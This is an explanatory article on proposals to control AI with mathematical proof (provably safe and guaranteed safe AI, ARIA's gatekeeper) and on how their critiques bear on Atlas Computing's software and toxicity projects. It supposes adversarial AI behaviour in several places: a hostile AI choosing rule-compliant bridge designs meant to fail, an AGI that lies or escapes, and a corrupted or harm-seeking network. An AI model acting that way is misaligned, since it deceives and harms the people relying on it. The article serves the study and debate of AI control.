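# Criticism of provably safe AI and what it means for Atlas Computing

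## What provably safe AI promises and what Atlas Computing set out to build

Provably safe AI is a proposal to control powerful artificial intelligence with mathematical proof. AI systems and the hardware they run on would operate only with a machine-checked proof that they meet stated safety requirements. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro set out the proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A year later, a larger group that included both of them described a wider family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Atlas Computing, a small US nonprofit, formed in October 2023 to build tools for part of this programme, chiefly tools for writing exact software requirements and checking software against them.

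The proposal has drawn steady criticism. Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can specify and model harm in the physical world well enough to prove its absence, and others doubt that a proof about code shows much about how a neural network will behave. Most of these critics write about Tegmark, Omohundro and their co-authors and do not mention Atlas. Readers usually have to infer whether an objection also applies to Atlas, which depends on what Atlas promised to prove.

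### A proof about two motors

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as described in a formal language, has a stated property. Suppose two motors turn the same shaft, and the shaft snaps if they pull against each other. A controller receives two requested speeds, r₁ and r₂, both whole numbers, positive for forward and negative for reverse. It sends the motors two commands, a and b.

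A specification is a precise formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Here it is that, for all requested speeds r₁ and r₂, the motor commands a and b satisfy a × b ≥ 0. The product is negative only when one command is forward and the other is reverse. If one request is positive and the other negative, the program sends zero to both motors; otherwise it passes the requests on unchanged. The proof covers these two cases. In the first, both commands are zero, so their product is zero. In the second, the commands equal the requests, which don't have opposite signs, so their product is not negative. These are the only cases, so the property holds for every pair of speeds, which testing individual pairs could not establish because there are infinitely many.

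For real systems, engineers write such proofs in a language like Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A small trusted program, the checker, then goes through the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow. A proof in this checkable form is called a proof certificate. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python. This makes AI useful here, because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that if a language model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

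Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. Kleppmann reports that as of 2009, verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 operating-system kernel had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. He expects AI to reduce that work sharply and the hard part to become writing the specification, because someone still has to know that the proved properties are the ones people care about.

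The proof about the motor controller would still be valid if an electrician wired one motor backwards, so that two forward commands drove the shaft in opposite directions, or if one motor were still spinning in reverse from the previous command when the next one arrived. It would also be valid if a programmer delivered a controller that only ever sends zeros, which meets the specification but is useless.

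Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular library for testing software against general properties. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes the problem as a chain that runs from the properties people want (things that should always or never be true) to the specification, then the implementation, and finally reality, which is what people actually care about. He sees a substantial difficulty at every link. A proof of correctness secures only the link between specification and implementation.

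Practitioners distinguish two gaps. The specification-implementation gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what the program does, and a proof can close it. The world-specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people need from the real world. The miswired motor and the controller that never moves are examples of this second gap, which no proof about the program will close.

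### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro went well beyond claiming that software can be correct. In their paper's subtitle, they call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better). They assume an adversary who may be cleverer than any human defender. Testing and training can make bad behaviour rarer, but such an adversary will look for whatever remains. They argue that proof can withstand this adversary because no degree of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Tegmark later explained in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that by "provable" he means that the laws of physics rule the harm out, a much stronger standard than evidence that would persuade a judge.

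They support the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This argument seems right for computers treated as mathematical objects, although a proof that exists in principle may be far too long for anyone to produce. Extending it beyond the computer requires a formal description of what lies outside, and they confidently claim that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Much of the later dispute is about whether that claim is true.

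Their design has two main parts. Proof-carrying code, which comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy given specifications. Provably compliant hardware would check these proofs and run only software that passes. Together they are supposed to stop an attack at many points. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the scheme, the design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans, the chips would not run uncertified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would each need their own proofs to operate.

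In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the AI systems people finally deploy would not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the useful algorithms. AI would then turn these into ordinary code, either by writing it directly or by reverse-engineering the trained network, and would prove that the code meets the specification. Humans would write the specification with AI's help. Tegmark and Omohundro considered the code and the proof to be the hard steps.

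They also listed more modest goals that they thought worth pursuing first, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. They wrote that this goal is quite easy to specify. Atlas's software work is much closer to these goals than to the virus example.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its levels

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the programme a more general and flexible form. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a certificate, or some comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification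 relative to the world model.

The world model lets a specification refer to outcomes as well as outputs. For the two motors, it would describe the wiring, the inertia of the rotors and the strength of the shaft. The specification could then forbid breaking the shaft rather than forbid a pair of commands. The proof could also cover the miswired motor, provided that the model included the true wiring.

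Each component comes in grades, according to how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
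| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that humans can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Even at these levels, the guarantee can be a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, with a full proof being the special case in which that limit is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this guaranteed probability is 99.9 percent over a thousand steps but only about 37 percent over a million.

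Some tasks need a much more complex world model than others. In one example, AI translates a program from one language to another, and the world model consists of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In another, AI proposes ways to stabilise the climate, and the world model is a model of the climate.

The tone also differs from that of 2023. Dalrymple and colleagues think their approach may be necessary, but they propose using it alongside testing and other methods. They recommend defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers of protection, and they expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious versions fail. An objection to "the only path" therefore does not necessarily apply to this version.

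### Atlas's founding plan

When Atlas Computing announced itself in April 2024, it had no office and a staff of two, chief executive Evan Miyazono and software lead Daniel Windham. It had raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk, and Protocol Labs, the technology company where Miyazono had led research.

Atlas planned to put safeguards outside the AI. Users would have tools for writing specifications that list at least the baseline safety requirements, and for examining those specifications with software that uses no machine learning. A separate system would generate candidate solutions with evidence that they meet the specification, and an automatic checker would review the evidence. Atlas contrasted this with current practice, in which people review AI output by hand if they review it at all. It saw the approach as a complement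 to building human values into AI systems.

One of the two domains Atlas chose to begin with was software. It wanted AI to help draw specifications out of old code or plain language, and then to produce both the program and its proof. Atlas Computing's two-page paper *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* adds tools that help people compare specifications and find edge cases in them. It also cites an estimate that verified code cost about twice as much as ordinary code in one project, and Atlas thought new tools might remove this difference. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, worked with Atlas on a report about such tools. *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (Lin, 2024) presented them as a way to spread formal verification across critical infrastructure "in years not decades".

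The other domain was biochemistry. Atlas hoped to organise a competition in forecasting toxicity, modelled on CASP, the long-running contest in predicting protein structures. It wanted to show that a useful and objective specification language can describe physical systems, with a list of a substance's biological activities as its vocabulary. This project got less attention from the start, and in February Miyazono (2024) told supporters in *Atlas Computing updates* that it was "pretty much on the back burner" for another month or two.

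Both projects drew on the design of Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million of backing for it. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, was the lead author of the 2024 paper and had worked closely with Miyazono at Protocol Labs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and lets it operate only within agreed limits, based on proof certificates. One of his sample specifications requires a less than one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

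Atlas was not part of that programme and, as of April 2024, had received no money from ARIA. Atlas said that Dalrymple would pursue the foundational questions on systems such as the electricity grid, while it would build prototypes and products that did not have to wait for his results, and would find users who might later adopt them.

ARIA has since moved closer to what Atlas first set out to do. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). It moves that plan's £18 million into verification tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also considers timely international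 agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

### Which claim Atlas made

Critics and supporters alike tend to run together three claims that need very different evidence.

1. Proving an AI safe. The subject of the proof is the AI itself, whatever anyone asks of it. Tegmark and Omohundro have this in mind when they describe an AGI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

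2. Proving that an AI's outputs meet a specification. The AI can remain a black box, but each plan, molecule or program it produces needs a proof before anyone uses it. Tegmark and Omohundro make this claim too, and the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for it.

3. Proving ordinary software correct. The statement to be proved contains nothing about AI, and it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the program.

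When the output is a program, proving the output correct means proving software correct. The two tasks differ when the output is a drug or a schedule for a power grid, because the specification then has to refer to bodies or grids and the proof needs a world model. Hatfield-Dodds makes similar distinctions. He rejects proofs about neural network weights as intractable and distrusts proofs that rely on a world model, but he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, so long as nobody offers it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

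Atlas's general plan relied on proofs about AI outputs, and its main project relied on proofs about software. Its founding documents contain no plan to prove a neural network safe. In a February 2024 update, Miyazono promised quantitative guarantees "in scoped domains" "rather than aiming for alignment in one fell swoop", with the gaps between domains to be filled in later. A year later, *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (Miyazono, 2025) argued for formal verification of AI-generated code. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* page describes support for a tool that generates and reviews specifications for code.

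The toxicity project is the important exception, because a specification of what is poisonous is a claim about human bodies, so the world-specification gap fully applies to it. Atlas's slogans were also more ambitious than its projects. Its profile in PL Network's *Atlas Computing Initiative* refers to "rules that AI must prove it's obeying" and to showing that "any system built has safety properties". A reader who knew Atlas only from those lines could reasonably think it aimed to prove AI itself safe.

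## Whether harm in the real world can be specified and modelled

Atlas's toxicity project needed a formal statement of what makes a substance poisonous, and critics doubt that anyone can write such statements well enough to support a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a proponent, names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson posted his critique on the online forum LessWrong in August 2024. He accepts that formal verification works for software and thinks it has made Mars landers more reliable, but he doubts that it will soon give strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most. Three of his five objections concern the description of the world that a proof would need.

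### From symbols to bodies

A proof derives symbolic statements from other symbolic statements. To prove something about the world, someone must first supply rules that describe it. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Omohundro disputed this in the comments. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that known physics already covers everything in ordinary life, since it holds up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. He also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to follow a system moment by moment. For example, a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with velocity v and displacement x from its resting point, has total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx². The spring pulls with force −kx, so the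 energy changes at the rate v(−kx) + kxv, which is zero. Because the energy is constant, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

Omohundro's example answers the point about short periods when a system has a known law of this kind. It helps much less with a living body, because nobody knows a comparable quantity that stays within limits if and only if a person stays healthy. Another commenter replied that knowing the fundamental equations is very different from having a usable model. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under high pressure, and engineers rely on measurements at each scale instead. A third commenter agreed with Omohundro about the physics but tended to agree with his critic about formal verification.

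Some physical systems allow useful proofs. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The proof covers part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults. Aircraft in flight have few relevant variables, and engineers know the equations of motion well.

Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats have no such simple model. He takes his main example from Tegmark and Omohundro, who want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety. To prove that an arbitrary sequence will not harm anyone, he argues, a verifier would have to simulate whole human bodies, with about 36 trillion cells each, for years. For comparison, he cites a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one cell, a bacterium with a stripped-down genome and about 2 billion atoms.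 Even if a human cell were no harder to simulate, and cells did not affect each other, simulating one body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois, which built the model, has since simulated the bacterium's whole cell cycle of roughly 100 minutes, but this hardly changes the comparison.

A simulation also needs starting values, and Dickson's third objection is that nobody can measure them. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample held some 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes, and Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thinks a complete map is unlikely in the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even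 perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from data, allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Dickson objects that this inference is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling, and that they offer no solution.

Dickson has shown that simulating everything from atoms up is hopeless for now, but a coarser model might be good enough. Toxicologists, for example, test substances on cells and animals and generalise from the results. Conclusions from a coarse model are only as reliable as the tests behind it, though, so they fall far short of Tegmark's standard that the laws of physics must rule out harm. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that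 the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong.

### A machine that demands a signature

Omohundro agreed that AI can't yet tell whether a DNA sequence is harmful, but said his proposal was much simpler. He said anyone can buy a DNA synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it makes. Under his proposal, the machine would make only sequences with a cryptographic signature from an approved source, such as a government database of safe sequences or a committee overseeing new research. Its hardware would detect tampering and erase the keys the machine needs to work.

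The property to prove is now that, for every sequence s, the machine synthesises s only if it has received a valid signature on s. This property has no term for infection, illness or people, so a verifier can check the machine's software against it without a model of the body. Verifying the tamper detection would be harder, and the proof would have to assume that nobody can forge a signature, but the task looks feasible. However, whoever signs has to judge whether the sequence is harmful, by the same fallible methods as today. If the committee signed the smallpox genome by mistake, the machine would make smallpox and the proof would remain valid.

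This would be an improvement on machines with no controls, and it resembles the rules that biohazard laboratories already follow. It is a much smaller claim than that of the 2023 paper, which required a proof of safety for every designed molecule. It could also hold back legitimate research if the signers were slow or too cautious. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 essay with the same title as Tegmark's talk, Hatfield-Dodds sets a related exercise, which is to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes but not the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity.

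Another commenter accused Dickson of attacking a broader claim than anyone had made, because proponents wanted only synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", not proofs that arbitrary DNA is safe. The complaint is partly right, since proponents did list narrow goals like this one. But Tegmark and Omohundro also make the broad claim in their virus example, and Dickson's argument is a fair answer to it. Omohundro later wrote that critics had read the implication backwards. He meant that if a system really guarantees a safety property, then a proof of that property exists, not that formal methods can produce a guarantee for any property.

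Even the narrow goal requires decisions about biology. A machine that rejects every genome on a list of known pathogens might still make a slightly altered version or an unlisted virus. It might also make a listed genome in pieces that someone could then join, as scientists did when they built an infectious horsepox virus from chemically synthesised DNA fragments. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how closely a sequence must match a listed genome, and how long it must be, before the machine should refuse to make it.

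### Small probabilities and determined attackers

Agustin Martinez-Suñé, who also commented on the essay, thought Dickson had described the goal unfairly, because guaranteed safe AI allows for a small, bounded probability of harm. Dickson answered that rare failures still matter when a single one could be catastrophic and someone is trying to cause it. He saw little value in a guarantee that a synthesiser will make a bioweapon no more than 1 percent of the time. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

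An attacker who can choose the input has a bigger advantage than one who can only keep trying. Suppose one sequence in a billion is dangerous and the machine makes whatever it receives. A random sequence is then very unlikely to be dangerous, but a terrorist who enters the right sequence is certain to get a dangerous product. A useful bound must therefore apply to the worst input as well as the average one, so that P(harm | x) ≤ ε for every input x an attacker could choose. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro makes a similar distinction between uncertainty that an adversary cannot affect, where ordinary probability is enough, and apparently random events that an adversary can influence.

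Martinez-Suñé is right about the definition, and a worst-case bound of one in a billion would be very valuable. But Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with only 50 percent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as a near-certain one, because both require simulating the AI system and large parts of the physical world. If so, settling for probabilities would save little work. Dickson's suspicion seems plausible for new viruses but less so for mechanical failures, where engineers can estimate probabilities by testing many copies of a part.

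### Design rules and a designer who wants a collapse

Omohundro's favourite evidence against Dickson's first objection is the world's roughly five million bridges. Many have stood for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers achieve this reliability with rules, equations and tables of material properties, all of which Omohundro would encode in Lean. An AI could then design a bridge and provide a certificate proving that the design follows the rules.

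A critic replied that he could deliberately build a bridge that follows today's rules and still falls down. The rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted a collapse would look for dangerous designs that the rules permit but no honest engineer would think of building.

The critic's argument is stronger. The certificate proves that a bridge design follows the rules, but not that following the rules makes a bridge safe. The evidence for that comes from the small share of permitted designs that honest engineers have built, and a hostile AI would choose from the permitted designs they haven't built.

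Omohundro largely accepted this. He said he had mentioned bridges only to show that existing models can support lasting confidence, and that protection from powerful adversaries would need more. He proposed using branch and bound to construct proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attackers. In this method, the verifier divides possible actions into regions and calculates a guaranteed limit on the damage in each. It discards regions where the limit is acceptable and divides the others further.

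One way to calculate such limits is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range, but the results can be much too wide. In Omohundro's example, x lies between 0 and 1 and the verifier must find the range of x − x. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into ten equal parts narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. With twenty variables, though, splitting each range into ten would create 10²⁰ regions. Better methods use the connections between variables, so this difficulty doesn't prove the task impossible.

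The choice of model can matter more than the calculation. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people, and Omohundro presented the collapse as a failure that provable design could help prevent. A commenter asked how anyone would prove that a ship won't lose power. Proving it from basic physics is hopeless, but proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Somebody has to choose a level of detail in between, and the resulting model may leave out some of the real threats.

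### Flaws in other people's systems

One commenter, a strong supporter of proof-carrying code, doubted that such proofs could show a program to be harmless to everyone else. It is realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors against each other or that attackers can't break into it. But the program might also trigger a flaw in an old version of MySQL, a widely used database, on someone else's server. A sequence of ordinary requests could do this, even if nobody has discovered the flaw. To rule it out, the proof would have to describe every system the program might reach, including its unknown flaws. The commenter expected biology to be much harder, since a computer's behaviour is at least exactly reproducible.

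Omohundro's broader answer is to protect the target by rebuilding software, hardware and other infrastructure so that each system comes with a proof that a specified class of attackers can't break it. If the database has no flaw to trigger, nobody needs to prove that every program that accesses it is harmless. Some critics object that verifying arbitrary software is impossible in general, and he replies that engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Omohundro's reply weakens this argument too, because an engineer who can choose the design can often avoid the hard cases.

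That strategy works much better for databases than for human bodies. Engineers can replace insecure servers, although replacing all of them could take decades, but nobody can redesign the human immune system to make it easier to verify. When people themselves are the target, the proof has to show that the incoming substance is harmless, and Dickson's objections apply again in full.

### A bet on a lock

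One of the fourteen projects that Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro list in *Provably Safe AI* is a much easier physical test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock has a few moving parts and no biology. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted the bet. Omohundro declined, saying that he thought these projects should happen but was not predicting that they would.

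Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design, with a proof that it resists mechanical picking, and has made at least three matching copies. If so, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if there are credible attempts and they all fail. The design must be available to the pickers in advance and allow at least a thousand different secure keys. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the copies, each man gives half his stake to charity. The team that runs LessWrong will settle disputes.

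Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. Ignoring the charity outcome, Goldhaber would break even on average with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 percent, so he could reasonably take the bet while expecting to lose. He later put his chance below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started in the six months before he wrote. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. As of July 2026 the two had announced no result, and the first deadline is the end of December.

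If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, that will be weak evidence about whether such a proof is possible. It will be stronger evidence that little work has gone into physical applications, even ones that proponents consider tractable.

A mechanical lock gives a better idea of what could go wrong. Hackaday's *Making The Most Pick-Proof Lock Yet* (2026) describes a lock by the inventor Works By Design, in which the key leaves its handle and travels inside the mechanism. A locksmith who had seen the computer model could not open it. The inventor had also added protection against bumping, where an attacker strikes a special key to make the pins jump. Then a member of a lock-picking community suggested that the lock might be vulnerable to impressioning, where an attacker gently turns a blank key, files it where the pins leave marks, and repeats. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s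 Unpickable Lock* (2026) reports that the lock picker Lock Noob opened the lock this way after more than an hour of filing, despite a plastic pin meant to prevent impressioning.

Nobody had formally verified this lock, so it has no bearing on who wins the bet. But even if the inventor had correctly proved that it resisted ordinary picking and bumping, Lock Noob would still have got in. A participant in the bet discussion expected this problem, saying that any definition of picking will have holes its author did not anticipate, so finding a good definition is a large part of the work. Another commenter on *Provably Safe AI*, who had worked in cryptography, warned that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to rest on a wrong definition of security.

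### Atlas's list of biological activities

None of these critics discusses Atlas's toxicity project, so applying their arguments to it is an inference. The bioactivity parameters Atlas Computing proposed to list are measurable effects of a substance on living material, such as how strongly it binds to a receptor or what concentration kills half the cells in a dish. A specification might require the activity aᵢ(m) of a molecule m to stay below a threshold tᵢ for every parameter i on the list. Laboratories can measure these effects without simulating a whole cell, let alone all 36 trillion in a human body.

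A list like this could capture known ways that chemicals cause harm. Drug developers, for example, already test whether a candidate blocks a channel in heart cells that helps keep the heartbeat regular. But the list would miss harm caused by unlisted mechanisms. Unless it included tests for them, it could also miss a substance that the liver turns into a poison, two drugs that are safe separately but harmful together, or a cancer that appears twenty years later. Viruses fit the scheme badly because they multiply and evolve, so the list would help little with Dickson's DNA example. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, much as Omohundro's committee would have to choose which sequences to sign.

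The proposed competition would have tested forecasts, presumably by comparing them with laboratory results. A good score would show that a model is usually right about the kinds of substance in the test. As with the bridge rules, someone looking for a poison would search for molecules that the model wrongly classes as harmless. The competition could therefore have produced better toxicity models and a measure of their errors, but no proof that a given substance is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something close to this in their footnote, which suggests inferring the missing facts about human cells from data. The competition would have been useful even if Dickson is right about everything else, because chemists and regulators need better toxicity forecasts.

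In April 2024 Atlas said it hoped to organise the competition, but it is unclear whether it took place. By February 2025 Miyazono was speaking about formal verification of software for cybersecurity, which suggests that Atlas had put most of its effort there.

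## Whether verified code tells us how an AI will behave

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 using a navigation system that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had formally verified. They used a tool called PropCheck, which explores every state a design can reach, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time and always misses some states. The verification ruled out design errors for every input the engineers had declared possible.

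Dickson uses the landing to show how much such a proof leaves out. The proof did not cover the physics of the descent, and a short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

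Software causes a larger share of the risk in some other settings. People who break into a bank over the internet often exploit a programming error, so a proof could help the bank more than the lander. Engineers designed both systems and can state what each part should do. But it is much harder to prove anything about the individual weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, because nobody designs them.

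### Bounds that widen with every layer

To prove that a network is safe on every input, a verifier can feed in ranges instead of single numbers and calculate what range could come out. This is the interval arithmetic that gave too wide a range for x − x, and the same error can occur at every layer of a network.

Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y. The next computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, which equal x and y, so the true range is still −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts u and v each between −2 and 2. It ignores that v must be 0 when u is 2, so it also puts the final results between −2 and 2. Each further pair of layers doubles the calculated range. After 20 layers it is −1,024 to 1,024, and after 80 it extends about a trillion in each direction, so the bound is correct but useless.

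Better verifiers track linear relationships and would solve this example exactly, but they still have to approximate the nonlinear steps. Language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. Attention turns scores s₁, s₂, … into weights with the softmax function, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ), which is especially awkward to approximate because a change in one score affects every weight.

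In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) found a fast, exact way to calculate the worst case for this step when the verifier has only a range for each score. They tested it on small models that tell handwritten zeros from ones, with every pixel allowed to vary slightly. In one setting, the share of images with a guaranteed answer rose from 20 to 78 percent. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. In artificial tests of attention alone, the method certified 18 percent of cases with four tokens, fewer than 1 percent with 16, and none with 32 or more, while language models routinely handle thousands of tokens.

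Rounding makes matters worse. Computers usually store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The systems that run large models don't always add numbers in the same order, so the same prompt can produce slightly different results on different runs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof treating these numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real network. Rezazadeh and Davoodi, for instance, give guarantees that hold for exact arithmetic, but they computed their main results with ordinary rounding.

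Omohundro answered this objection in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*. He said that number formats are precisely defined, so a proof can use ranges wide enough to contain every possible rounding error. Another commenter replied that for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the ranges would become too wide to prove anything, and the verifier would have to assume instead that rounding errors are random. The commenter also thought that an adversary who controlled the order of the additions could push the model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the stronger guarantee, that the model is safe under every possible rounding error, is false, and better verifiers could not prove it.

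### A proof about the largest of four numbers

A proof can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny single-layer transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They reverse-engineered the weights and found that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy the ones they attend to.

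The simplest proof runs a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter one relies on the fact that if one of these one-layer networks is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it is also right on the more varied sequences built from them. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

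| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate, with cruder limits on the errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks were equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changed. The proofs that use the least compute give weak guarantees because small errors combine, and a proof that doesn't include how they combine has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle, and they suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers.

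In 2025, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, called the paper approximately a negative result. He had regarded this line of work as the last chance to verify neural networks before AI becomes very powerful. He argued that if a toy problem already takes this many resources, proofs about real models would be infeasible.

Later work has made progress on parts of networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive such proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that translates a model's internal activity into more understandable features. Previously, researchers had to devise a proof by hand for each model and task. The crosscoder method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of a small story-writing model, but none for the whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has the narrower aim of checking claims about small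 circuits inside a network, such as whether a circuit matches a reference program over a stated range of inputs.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked mainly on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They certified how closely auxiliary networks match its individual layers, but their verifier could not yet handle the full model. They also found that replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token 21 percent of the time. A verifier cannot prove that a model is stable under rewording if it isn't. Dougherty's pessimism about whole language models therefore still looks right.

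### Leaving the network unproven

Most proponents would require a proof about what the network produces, not about the network itself. Omohundro says this output could be a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to Yoshua Bengio discovering a better way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio to write down the algorithm and would then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

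Suppose the AI delivers a program p and a proof q that p meets the specification S. A checker C examines them, and if C works correctly, then

C(S, p, q) = accept ⇒ p meets S.

This statement does not include the network's weights, so it holds even if the network is confused, someone has corrupted its training data, or it is trying to cause harm. Rounding errors inside the network don't matter either, because the checker's only inputs are the finished program and proof.

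This fully answers the objection about weights whenever the task needs a program that somebody can specify. It is also becoming practical. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI systems given only a specification had produced a verified program in 82 percent of tests in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

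### Learned skills, loops and advice

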